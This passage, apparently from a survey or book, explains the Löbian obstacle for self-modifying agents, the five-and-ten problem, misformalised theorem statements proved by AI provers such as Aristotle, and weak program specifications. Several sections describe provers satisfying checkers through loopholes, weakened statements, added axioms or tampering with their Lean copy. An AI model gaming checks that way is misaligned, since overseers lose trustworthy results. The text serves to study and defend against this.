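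A classical planner comes close to acting only on a proof, since it returns a plan only after working out that the plan ends in a goal state. But it does this by listing every action, and an agent that builds a cleverer successor can't list what the successor will do. If it could, it would have little need for the successor. The agent has to show that the successor's actions will be acceptable without knowing what they are.

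Proofs looked attractive because small risks add up. If an agent rewrites itself a million times and each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of damaging its goal, the goal has only about a 37% chance of surviving. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but consider it a natural one for reasoning about the source code of an agent's future versions.

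Their own agent has a part called the suggester, which may be very clever and need not be trustworthy. The suggester proposes an action, with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as that of a fallback such as doing nothing. A simple verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action, and otherwise it takes the fallback. Anyone who trusts the proof system and the agent's model of the world can conclude that the agent will do no worse in expectation than the fallback, whatever the suggester proposes.

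### Why the parent cannot trust its successor

Suppose the disk agent, A, wants to hand its job over to a new version, B. Both use the same proof system, S. B will take an action a only after proving P(a), the statement that the thesis survives a. Before starting B, A tries to prove that the thesis will be safe:

1. B's code lets it take an action a only if it has found a proof of P(a) in S.
2. So whichever action B takes, S can prove that the thesis survives it.
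3. Whatever S proves is true, so the thesis survives.

A can establish the first two steps by reading B's code, but it can't take the third. Write □P for "S can prove P". The third step needs □P(a) → P(a) for every action a, and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows what that would cost. It applies to any proof system that can handle basic arithmetic:

> If S can prove □P → P, then S can prove P. In symbols: □(□P → P) → □P.

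S can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only if it can prove P itself. If S could supply the third step for every action, it could therefore prove P(a) for every action, and B could find a proof in favour of any of them. For example, S could prove that the thesis survives delete(thesis).

If P is a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □P → P amounts to the statement that S is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore implies Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

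The proof is short. Assume that S can prove □P → P. S can also construct a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → P, or "if this sentence is provable, then P". It then reasons as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then □L → P is provable too, because it is equivalent to L.
2. □L is also provable, because S can check the proof of L.
3. Those two give a proof of P. So □L → □P.
4. By the assumption, □P → P. So □L → P.
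5. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so S has now proved L, and therefore □L.
6. P follows from □L and step 4.

A can still accept any particular proof that B shows it, because A can check the steps itself. But A can't approve in advance the proofs that B has yet to find, and finding those proofs is the reason for building B. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

### Letting the system trust itself

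The simplest response is to add the missing step as an axiom that whatever the system proves, with this axiom included, is true. By Löb's theorem, the enlarged system can prove everything, so it is inconsistent.

Fallenstein and Soares use an informal example, the procrastination paradox, to show that the problem also arises outside formal proofs. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when, so its goal is F `pressed`. It can press the button now or wait, in which case it will face the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway. Since the button gets pressed either way, the agent concludes that it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed.

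A deadline would stop the informal argument, because at the last step the agent has no next version to rely on. But it wouldn't make the self-trusting system consistent.

An agent that uses ordinary set theory does press the button. It can't prove that its next version's reasoning is sound, so it can't justify waiting, and it falls back on pressing. The obstacle that blocks harmless rewrites is thus also what prevents procrastination, and a good solution has to remove one without bringing back the other. The main attempts each give something up:

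| Attempt | How the parent comes to trust its successor | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Descending chain | T₀ is ordinary set theory, and each further system adds "whatever the previous system proves is true". An agent using T₇ can trust one using T₆. | After seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀ and can justify no more. Each successor also has a weaker system. |
| Guarded sequence | Each system trusts the next one as long as a certain check succeeds. | The first system proves that one of the checks will fail. |
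| Unknown number k | Trust holds while k is positive, and each successor uses up one unit of k. | The agent's conclusions depend on k, which has no clear meaning. |
| Sequence of sound systems | Each system trusts the next one, but only about certain statements of the form "for every n, …". | The agent has no such trust about other statements, including most that contain "eventually". |

The first three come from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. In the guarded sequence, check number n might be that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. Arithmetic can confirm this for any particular n, but it cannot prove it for all n. If the first system could prove it for all n, it could trust itself and would be inconsistent. It avoids this by proving that set theory contains a contradiction, which hardly any mathematician believes. With the unknown number, one can show from outside the system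 that k may be arbitrarily large, so the chain need not end, but the agent never learns this.

The last attempt, which Fallenstein and Soares describe, seems the most useful. It requires a statement that begins with "for every n" and continues with something a computer can check, such as "the thesis still exists at step n". This suits G `thesis` well. It doesn't suit F `pressed`, but since every system in the sequence proves only true statements, an agent can't use them to procrastinate forever. The approach can also handle a total of discounted rewards, because distant rewards count for so little that two totals can be compared by checking finite stretches of time.

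Another relaxation counts an action as acceptable if it is safe or if S can prove that it is acceptable. An action's acceptability then follows from its own provability, so by Löb's theorem S can prove that every action is acceptable, including delete(thesis). *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) revives an old suggestion that looks similar but is more careful. The parent proves only that proofs of safety will exist later. People who trust S can conclude from this that the successor's actions will be safe, even though S can't prove it.

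The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that doing so is better than carrying on. Fallenstein and Soares add that the machine can't prove a rewrite would be strictly better than staying as it is, because it can't prove that its present proof system is consistent. If the system were inconsistent, the machine might approve any policy, and that policy could happen to be the best one.

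### The five-and-ten problem

Proof-based agents can fail even without a successor. An agent has to choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and it wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the agent A and its world U as two short programs, roughly like this:

```
A:  for a long time, search for proofs of statements of the form
        (A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y),  with x, y in {0, 5, 10}
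    if the search finds one with x > y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10

U:  if A = 10, return 10
    if A = 5, return 5
```

Each program can refer to the other's code. A takes the ten unless it finds a proof that taking the five is better. If the search is long enough, A always finds such a proof and takes the five. Let P be the statement "if A takes the five it gets 5, and if A takes the ten it gets 0".

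1. Suppose P is provable. Then A's search finds a proof of P.
2. Since 5 is more than 0, A takes the five.
3. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. A doesn't take the ten, so "if A takes the ten it gets 0" is true as well, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. S can carry out this argument itself.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. A finds the proof and takes the five.

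Nothing in this proof is false. The robot in the maze relied on the same feature of the conditional when it parked on the obstacle's goal, but the robot satisfied its formula, while this agent does badly by its own standard. It rejects the ten because of a statement that is true only because it rejects the ten, and thinking for longer doesn't help.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the first step of the argument treats "P is provable" and "A's search finds a proof of P" as the same, when they can be very different. This is a fair criticism of the short version, in which a proof might exist but be too long for A to find. However, there are versions of Löb's theorem for limited searches, and Vladimir Slepnev's earlier example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* avoids this problem in another way. He gives the agent a separate program that goes through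 all possible proofs until it finds the misleading one. The agent confirms that the proof is valid and takes the worse option.

Slepnev's proof-finder is malicious, but he shows that a harmless-looking one could do the same by accident. Suppose the world runs a long calculation before it pays out the ten. A proof that the ten is better has to include that calculation, but the misleading proof doesn't, so it stays about as short as before. An agent that checks short proofs first may therefore find the misleading one first.

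The simplest proof-based agent avoids the 5-and-10 problem because, as Fallenstein explains in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, it needs to prove a → φ only for the action it takes. If the goal is to get at least $7, the agent can't prove "if the agent takes the five, it gets at least $7" and then take the five, because the statement would then be false, and a sound system proves nothing false. The problem arises only when the agent compares the action it takes with one it doesn't take.

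But someone has to choose the figure of 7, and an agent with a goal of at least $4 may take the five. A more practical design takes a fallback action unless it can prove that another action is better. Fallenstein shows that the obvious version of this design has the same weakness, because it compares two actions. If the fallback is the ten, the agent can prove that taking it would yield only $1 and so take the five, which makes the proof's conclusion true because the agent never takes the ten. The suggester and verifier avoid this only because Fallenstein and Soares assume that someone has already given the agent a function that assigns an expected utility to every action, taken or not.

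### Attempts to repair the comparison

One of Slepnev's solutions is called "playing chicken". Before doing anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action. In a sound system, no such proof can then exist. The loop above fails because, to show that P follows from its own provability, S would have to prove that A won't take the ten, and that proof would make A take it. Whether the solution works depends on how thoroughly A searches. It also means the disk agent must remain unable to prove that it will never delete the thesis, even though its owner would like such a proof.

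Using probabilities doesn't automatically help. An action is usually evaluated by its expected utility given that the agent takes it. If the agent is certain that it won't take the ten, calculating this means dividing by a probability of zero. Adding a little uncertainty makes the division possible, but Demski and Garrabrant find that the answer can still be absurd. Their example is an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would probably come to harm. So it concludes that going right is dangerous and keeps going left.

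An agent could instead try every action occasionally, at random times it can't predict. Over many similar choices, it would learn what the ten is worth. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes this method, called epsilon-exploration, as the probabilistic counterpart of playing chicken. The post finds the same fault in logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements by letting simulated traders bet on them. A trader can bet that the untried action would turn out badly and never lose money, because the agent never tries it.

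Exploration has its own drawbacks. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a candidate for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read the candidate's source code. A theft that happens as a rare random exploration might go unpunished because the interviewer can't predict it, but the interviewer would reject a candidate with a settled policy of stealing. Exploration therefore teaches the candidate the wrong lesson about stealing. It could also lead the disk agent to delete the thesis, which no owner would want.

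A respondent to a later proposal, *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, said that it works here but is basically causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by changing only the action and following its effects. The respondent warned that this approach might fail on other problems that researchers had designed proof-based agents to solve. No repair is generally accepted. Demski and Garrabrant say they aren't worried that future machines will get stuck choosing between banknotes. They use the problem as evidence that nobody has a good theory of how an agent that is part of the world should consider actions it won't take.

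### From proofs to expected utility

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this and defines an agent as trusting another agent, or its own later self, when it would not prefer to modify that agent if it could. This definition requires no proof that the successor is right.

Ordinary expected-utility agents can fail this test too. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that would pay gains $45 on average. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that decides at that point will refuse. So before the toss, the agent has a reason to rewrite itself to pay on heads.

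Demski and colleagues use updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. They prove results for two versions. In the first, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start, meaning an action for every possible observation. Every self-modifying policy has a counterpart that behaves identically without self-modification, so if only behaviour affects the payoff, the agent has no reason to prefer the self-modifying one. They call this result unsatisfying because the agent has settled everything in advance and never needs to trust a later decision.

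The second version chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic, but the agent can fail to coordinate its own choices. Suppose it chooses between a green and a red button twice, with no memory of its first choice, and gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red. To show that such an agent won't want to modify itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that problems like this don't arise. They also assume that each modification changes the agent's response to only one observation.

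A further assumption is that the agent's estimate of how well a later choice will turn out is at least as high as it would be if the agent already knew what it would choose. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. This is close to the foresight the parent was supposed to do without. The paper presents the theorems as sketches and says that such results are a long way from giving significant practical advice.

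When Demski invited people to join this work in *Seeking Collaborators*, a reader asked how much the Löbian obstacle still mattered. Demski replied that he was no longer interested in the approach based on Löb's theorem. Probabilistic results seemed strong enough to him, and their solutions looked less suspicious. By a suspicious solution he presumably meant something like a system that has to believe set theory is inconsistent. He also thought it better to prove that a whole system has certain safety properties, and keeps them, than to prove something about every action. He still expected reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents.

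Probability has not clearly solved the problem. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier system, which used probabilities to get around the Löbian obstacle, was subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

Engineers who build self-rewriting agents have mostly not required proofs. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* takes its name partly from Schmidhuber's design, but it scores each new version of the agent by how well it performs on tasks and keeps a growing archive of versions. Testing the versions is far easier than proving anything about them, but like any test, it can have false accepts.

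### Proofs with a fixed checker

Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own proofs. People can still trust the system, and the limit doesn't affect an agent that never replaces its verifier. The disk owner could install a verifier that lets the agent delete a file only with a proof that a copy exists elsewhere. The agent could then change its planning methods without anyone having to prove the new ones sound, because every deletion would still have to pass the same verifier. Some proposals for very capable AI rely on a similar arrangement.

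The agent must be unable to alter the verifier, and the verifier must be simple enough for people to trust. The condition it checks must also be one that the agent can prove reasonably often. Many useful actions have no proof of safety, so an agent that needs one for every action will spend most of its time on the fallback.

Each proof also depends on domain assumptions, such as "archive(f) writes a readable copy to tape", so the verifier will allow the deletion even if the tape drive is faulty.

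## Proving the wrong statement in machine-checked mathematics

Machine-checked mathematics is the largest current test of formal goals, with theorem statements as the goal formulas and AI provers as the agents. It avoids many of the ways a formal goal can fail, because a theorem about whole numbers doesn't depend on tape drives or sensors. The main remaining risk is writing the wrong statement. A misformalisation is a formal statement that doesn't mean what the informal one means, and proving it can produce a false accept that no check of the proof will catch.

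### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorem statements and proofs as code. Most of this work builds on Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics. A prover can search for a proof by any method, but it must produce a complete formal proof, which a small program called the kernel checks against the statement. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) points out that a proof that passes this check is guaranteed to establish its statement, so nobody has to read the proof. An author who hasn't finished a proof can write `sorry` in the gap, and Lean records this as an extra axiom. People who grade provers normally accept only proofs that use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

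The guarantee covers only the formal statement. Lean has conventions that can surprise a mathematician: its natural numbers start at 0, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0, and dividing natural numbers rounds down. So 1/2 × 2 equals 0 if Lean treats the numbers as natural numbers and 1 if it treats them as fractions. This example comes from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes an open collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, hosted by Google DeepMind. Of these, 1,642 are open research problems.

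When a question asks for a value, a prover may be able to satisfy the checker by restating the question. If asked for the smallest number with property P, it could define its answer as "the smallest number with property P" and prove that this is correct. Lean can check that an answer is correct but not that it is informative. The collection therefore keeps each answer in a separate definition, where a person can inspect it.

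### Three problems from Erdős

The mathematician Paul Erdős left a great many open problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Many are short and elementary enough to write in Lean, which makes them popular targets for AI provers and useful for seeing how a short statement can go wrong.

Problem 707 is about Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose differences are all distinct. The set {1, 2, 4} is a Sidon set, but {1, 2, 3} isn't, because 2 − 1 = 3 − 2. A perfect difference set modulo v is a Sidon set in which each remainder from 1 to v − 1 is the difference of exactly one ordered pair of members. For example, {1, 2, 4} is a perfect difference set modulo 7, because its six differences leave the remainders 1 to 6 once each when divided by 7. Erdős conjectured that every finite Sidon set extends to a perfect difference set, and offered $1,000 for a proof or disproof.

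Alexeev and Mixon (2025), in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, disproved this with the set {1, 2, 4, 8, 13}. While writing the paper, they found that Marshall Hall had published a different counterexample in 1947, about three decades before Erdős first posed the problem. They wondered whether Hall's proof had a flaw that everyone else knew about, so they had ChatGPT write Lean proofs of both counterexamples. The Formal Conjectures collection already had a Lean statement of the conjecture. In ordinary notation it was:

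> For every finite Sidon set A, there are a set of integers B and a natural number v such that A ⊆ B and B is a perfect difference set modulo v.

The formal statement mistakenly allowed v to be 0. Two integers are equal modulo 0 only if they are the same integer, so a perfect difference set modulo 0 is an infinite set in which every nonzero integer occurs exactly once as a difference. One can extend any finite Sidon set to such a set by adding two numbers x and x + d for each missing difference d, with x far enough from the existing elements that no difference repeats. The formal statement was therefore true, although Erdős's conjecture is false, and a prover could have produced a valid Lean proof that seemed to show Erdős was right.

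Alexeev and Mixon added the condition v ≠ 0. As a precaution, they also proved some simple facts about their definitions, such as that every perfect difference set is a Sidon set. This is good practice, but that fact also holds when v = 0, so proving it wouldn't have exposed the original mistake.

Problem 124 is harder to classify. It concerns sets of whole numbers, all at least 3, used as bases, where the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. For any such set, can every sufficiently large number be written as a sum of powers of its bases, using each power of each base at most once?

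The answer depends on whether 1 counts as a power, since d⁰ = 1. If it does, the powers of 3, 4 and 7 in order are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. Each is at most one more than the sum of everything before it, and every positive whole number is a sum of terms from a list with this property. The same holds for any qualifying bases. When the next power on the list is a, the earlier powers of a base d add up to at least (a − 1)/(d − 1), so the earlier powers of all the bases together add up to at least a − 1, which completes the proof. If 1 does not count, the list begins 3, 4, 7, 9 and the argument fails at the first step. This harder version also needs the hypothesis that the bases have no common factor, because otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor.

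In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, proved the easy version in Lean. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), an online discussion of the result, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard first asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm that the statement was correct. Bloom replied that it was a correct version of a question Erdős asked in two problem collections in 1997, but that the original 1996 paper asked the harder one. Perhaps Erdős meant the harder question in both collections and wrote it down wrongly. Bloom called this pure speculation, and noted that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it.

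The Lean statement did contain a different mistake. According to *Formal Conjectures*, it had an unintended extra hypothesis. An extra hypothesis makes a theorem weaker, so Aristotle could have proved less than was intended, but its proof never used the hypothesis.

In problem 728 the difficulty was that nobody was sure what the question was. It asks how large the gap a + b − n can be if a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!. Without further conditions this is trivial. If b = n, then the gap is a and both products are a! n!, so the gap can be as large as one likes. The versions differ in how they exclude such cases (log is the natural logarithm):

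| Version | Conditions on a and b | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| First Lean statement, following the source | both more than εn, for every ε > 0 | more than C log n |
| Corrected Lean statement | both more than εn, for small ε | between C log n and C′ log n |
| Theorem that the AI systems proved | both between εn and (1 − ε)n | between C₁ log n and C₂ log n |

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how the problem was settled. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The problem was vaguely worded on the website at the time, and after some discussion the people on its forum agreed on what the problem was and that he had solved only part of it. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the agreed version. It could, and Aristotle finished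 a second Lean proof on 6 January, which the forum accepted as a full solution. Both proofs were valid in Lean, but only the people on the forum could decide which one answered Erdős's question, and they did so partly by examining the first proof.

### Kinds of mistake

By the time of the paper, contributors to the Formal Conjectures collection had corrected 291 misformalisations. *Formal Conjectures* sorts them into three levels, according to whether the mistake lies in the translation, in something the informal text left out, or in the informal text itself. The levels divide further into six types:

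| Level | Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic: misreading how Lean parses an expression | 9 | A misplaced bracket puts "= ∞" inside a limit instead of after it |
| Translation | Semantic: missing how Lean represents something | 103 | "Every coefficient is odd" is false of every polynomial, because Lean gives a polynomial infinitely many coefficients, all 0 beyond its degree |
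| Translation | Misrepresentation: getting the logic or the hypotheses wrong | 140 | The question is whether some graph exists, but the formula fixes the graph's vertices in advance |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | 23 | The source means "for all large N", and the formula covers every N |
| Source | Reporting: the statement changed as people repeated it | 15 | "At most ℵ₀" became "exactly ℵ₀" |
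| Source | Mathematical: the source itself is wrong | 1 | Problem 728 |

Translation accounts for 87% of the total. The mistake in problem 707 is presumably semantic, since it arose because Lean's natural numbers include 0. But these figures count only mistakes that someone noticed and fixed, so they may reflect which mistakes are easy to notice more than which are common. A Lean expert can spot a wrong bracket without knowing the subject. The paper orders the levels by how hard their mistakes are for such a person to fix, with mistakes in the source the hardest.

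Sometimes the informal statement has to be corrected instead. Problem 978 was originally to determine whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values that no (k − 2)th power divides. Several attempts to write this in Lean showed that the question needed extra hypotheses, which the informal version now includes.

### How often the statement is wrong

After releasing a fixed sample of 100 statements, the researchers also audited all of them by hand and with language models, and found 14 that did not match their informal versions. They treat 14 as a lower bound. Seven of the 14 were still sensible problems, at least as hard as the intended ones. Four were impossible to prove as written. The other three were weaker than intended, so a prover could get credit for them without proving the real theorem.

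The 14% figure is high, given that every contribution to the collection has to pass review by people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. The figure for research mathematics may be higher, since 43 of the 100 statements were simple sanity checks or basic facts about definitions.

Provers seem to prove the wrong statement more often when they write the statement themselves. Igor Rivin's *From 67% to 97%* (2026) reports running Aristotle on 823 problems from a classic textbook by Pólya and Szegő. Aristotle had to translate each problem into Lean and then prove it. It produced a complete proof for 97.6% of the problems, but its formal statement was faithful to the original for only 67.3%. For at least 30% of the problems, it therefore produced a valid proof of a different statement.

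One of the problems is to prove that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, placed on either pan of a balance, can weigh every positive whole number in exactly one way. Aristotle proved that there is always a way but left out "exactly one". For another problem, it proved several preliminary results but never stated the theorem itself. That looks more like unfinished work than a misunderstanding, but it counts as a success if every error-free file does.

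Rivin's figures need some caution because he doesn't explain how he judged whether a statement was faithful, and he was promoting a rival tool for which he reports 97.4%. Among the general language models he tested, the share of faithful statements ranged from 16.1% to 85.2%, with GPT-5.4 the highest, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, the gap between the two numbers for Aristotle is too big for strict marking alone to explain. *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026) describes a milder version of the same problem in its use of Aristotle to solve eight problems in group theory. Aristotle mostly stated the problems correctly, but sometimes chose a definition other than the intended one or combined parts of several.

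*AIProver* (2026) calls the question of whether a formal theorem states the informal one undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it in every case. It uses several language models as judges, all of which have to agree. In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) assign this check to a separate reviewing agent, which compares each target theorem with the source before any proving starts. The reviewer can't edit anything, and the agents that write proofs can't judge the statements. Checking first matters because one wrong target can waste all the work that follows, which may be hundreds of lemmas in a long project.

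### Using provers to find bad statements

A prover that finds loopholes can also help close them. The maintainers of the Formal Conjectures collection regularly run provers on its statements and their negations. If a prover disproves the formal version of a known theorem, the formal version is almost certainly wrong. If it settles a supposedly hard open problem in a few lines, a person should read those lines. For the first version of problem 707, such a proof would begin by setting v to 0, which would make the mistake obvious. People who inspect the results mostly find misformalisations.

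The method works best on large mistakes, because a statement that is much too strong is often easy to disprove, and one that is much too weak is often easy to prove. The method would probably miss Aristotle's version of the weighing problem, which is true and has a proof that looks reasonable for a textbook exercise. A wrong statement that is as hard as the right one may go unnoticed while both remain open.

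Mistranslated statements may also be overrepresented among those a prover settles, if they are easier to settle than correct ones. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, tested language models on 492 conjectures about integer sequences, which another group had translated into Lean with an AI agent. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them. Adamczewski did not check the translations further, and expects that some are wrong and that the wrong ones are easier to settle. As an invented example, if 5% of the statements were mistranslated and a prover settled 80% of those and 27% of the rest, about 13% of the settled statements would be mistranslated. The real share may be much lower, since a human review of the 44 conjectures that an earlier system had settled found no mistranslations. But people announce the settled statements, so a low error rate across the whole collection is not enough reassurance.

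Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, took more care over a smaller set. Bloom chose 65 of the 652 Erdős problems that were still open, looking for difficult ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal. They became 68 Lean statements:

- Fifty came from Formal Conjectures. If the collection had several versions of a problem, Bloom picked the one that represented it best.
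- An automatic system wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked each against the original problem.
- If a problem was vague, Bloom chose the question that seemed closest to its spirit, which was usually the hardest one.
- One famous problem asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 match. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so it became three statements, one for each number.

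A model can score by proving a statement or by disproving it. With $300 for each statement, GPT-6 Astra settled two and four other models settled none. Further attempts, many with more money, brought the total to five. Bloom wrote an informal account of each solution. This also helps check the statements, because a proof that exploits a loophole tends to look odd once explained. The five solutions contain substantial arguments. The disproof of problem 1, for instance, builds its counterexamples from a sequence of matrices.

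Having the problems' curator, Bloom, check every statement is about as good as vetting gets, but it requires a curator who has the time. It also makes Bloom's reading of a vague problem the official one. That is fine for a benchmark, since the models all face the same question, but it is a weaker guarantee that the statement matches what Erdős meant.

Another safeguard is to write the statement well before anyone has a proof, so that people who want the result can't adjust it to fit the proof they have. OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, used the statement already in Formal Conjectures with only technical changes. People also used existing statements to confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials.

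### Faults in the checking software

Lean's kernel is small, but a lot of software surrounds it, and faults in that software have let some provers get invalid proofs accepted. The kernel itself has had at least one such fault, since fixed. A prover with access to a computer might also change a definition that the statement uses, add an axiom, or interfere with its own copy of Lean.

Benchmarks now re-check proofs in a separate environment. Adamczewski and Bloom use Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. It receives only the text of the proof and compiles it in isolation. It checks that the statement and every definition behind it match a trusted copy, and that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. Then it runs the proof through Lean's kernel again. People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolation.

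Different checkers don't always agree. When Adamczewski re-checked the 147 successes in the integer-sequence test, Comparator rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that the first checker had rejected for lack of computing resources, which brought the total to 144. The change came from a fault in the statements as much as from one in the checker.

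For the most important results, people run several kernels written by different programmers, so that a bug in one is unlikely to matter. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) cites files in which six kernels accept the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *ProofVMM* (2026) gives the length of that proof as 17 million lines and cites an audit that covered the statement as well as the proof. Lean already had a statement of the hypothesis before the proof existed. Nobody is going to read all 17 million lines, but people still can and need to read the statement and the definitions it depends on, which are only a tiny part of the whole.

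### Weak specifications for programs

The same tools can prove that a program meets a specification. Here the specification is the goal formula, and an agent has to write both a program and a proof that the program satisfies it. If the specification is too weak, a useless program will do. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and tries it on the list 3, 1, 3:

| What the specification requires of the output | A useless program that satisfies it | Its output |
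|---|---|---|
| It is in order, smallest first | Always return an empty list | (empty) |
| It also has the same length as the input | Return that many zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| It also contains the same values, however often each occurs | Keep one copy of each value and fill up with copies of the smallest | 1, 1, 3 |
| It also contains each value as often as the input does | None: the output has to be correct | 1, 3, 3 |

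The third specification is the dangerous one because it sounds complete. It gives the right answer for any list without repeated numbers, so a few tests might not reveal the problem.

The last specification determines the output completely but doesn't constrain anything else about the program. A program that tries every possible ordering until it finds a sorted one also satisfies it. With 20 different numbers there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so the program might never finish in practice. The specification also allows the program to delete a file while sorting, unless the programming language makes that impossible.

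Mistakes are easier to notice in a program than in a theorem because people can run the program. If it wrongly returns an empty list, the user will notice within seconds. A proof of the wrong theorem has no output, so the only way to notice the mistake is to read the statement. Running a program helps less when the faulty cases are rare, and those are usually the cases for which people wanted a proof.

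The right specification for sorting is shorter than most sorting programs and easy to recognise as correct. A hospital's appointment system has no specification this simple. Its specification may be as long as the program and contain as many mistakes, and an agent that writes both can easily put the same misunderstanding in both.

### The Yang–Mills proof

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. This theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists had used it successfully for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined. Such a proof is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half is a separate question called the mass gap.

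OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, which examined it before publication. The *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* from KITP, the physics institute in Santa Barbara where Gross works, describes the aim as interpreting the AI's result. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a statement dated 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean version agreed with the informal account.

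This was much harder than checking an Erdős problem. A statement about Sidon sets needs only a few lines of definitions, and the statements about Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis were already written in Lean before anyone had a proof. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) remarks that *PhysLean*, a library of physics in Lean, didn't even have a definition of a quantum field theory. Whoever stated the theorem therefore had to decide how to define its subject.

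Existence theorems are especially easy to state too weakly. In the STRIPS example, any box at place b satisfied the goal, whichever box the owner had in mind. Similarly, the theorem "there is a quantum field theory with these properties" is true if any theory has them. Theories of particles that never interact satisfy the usual general requirements for a quantum field theory, and mathematicians have understood these theories for a long time. A useful statement has to include enough properties to single out Yang–Mills theory.

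On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that OpenAI's original formal theorem was slightly too weak, because proving it did not quite show that OpenAI had constructed Yang–Mills theory in particular. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Lean's check of the original theorem could not have shown that it would.

Lean would have accepted the proof even if the construction had failed the stronger tests, because it would still have been a valid proof of the original theorem. Finding out whether the construction met them required people who knew what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory well enough to write down what the theorem left out. Five of them spent about a month on the first submission, and they were still recruiting experts to assess the rest of OpenAI's material.

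The committee also concluded that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work the construction rests on. It had held back OpenAI's files while it checked them, which caused a good deal of controversy. This convinced its members that a short, fixed delay before release is worthwhile, so that a proof can appear with an account of what it does and does not establish. But they didn't think the group that applies such a rule should also set it. They released all of OpenAI's remaining material, marked it as unassessed, and noted the problems they already knew of.

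## Checking a specification before an agent uses it

Few specifications will get a month of attention from five experts. More often, one person reads the formula, perhaps runs some automatic checks, and gives it to the agent. Software can check any trace against the formula, but it can't check the formula against what the author meant, which only the author knows.

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that checking whether a specification matches the user's intention is now the main obstacle to reliable AI-written software. Programmers can test code against a specification, but only the user can say whether the specification is right. Suppose someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. They might want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that repeats. Each reading can be specified precisely, and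 a program can provably satisfy the one the user didn't want.

Lahiri recommends two measures of a specification's quality. Both need a set of tests, each of which pairs an input with a correct output.

- Soundness means that the specification accepts all the correct outputs. An unsound specification has false rejects. (A planner's soundness is a different property.)
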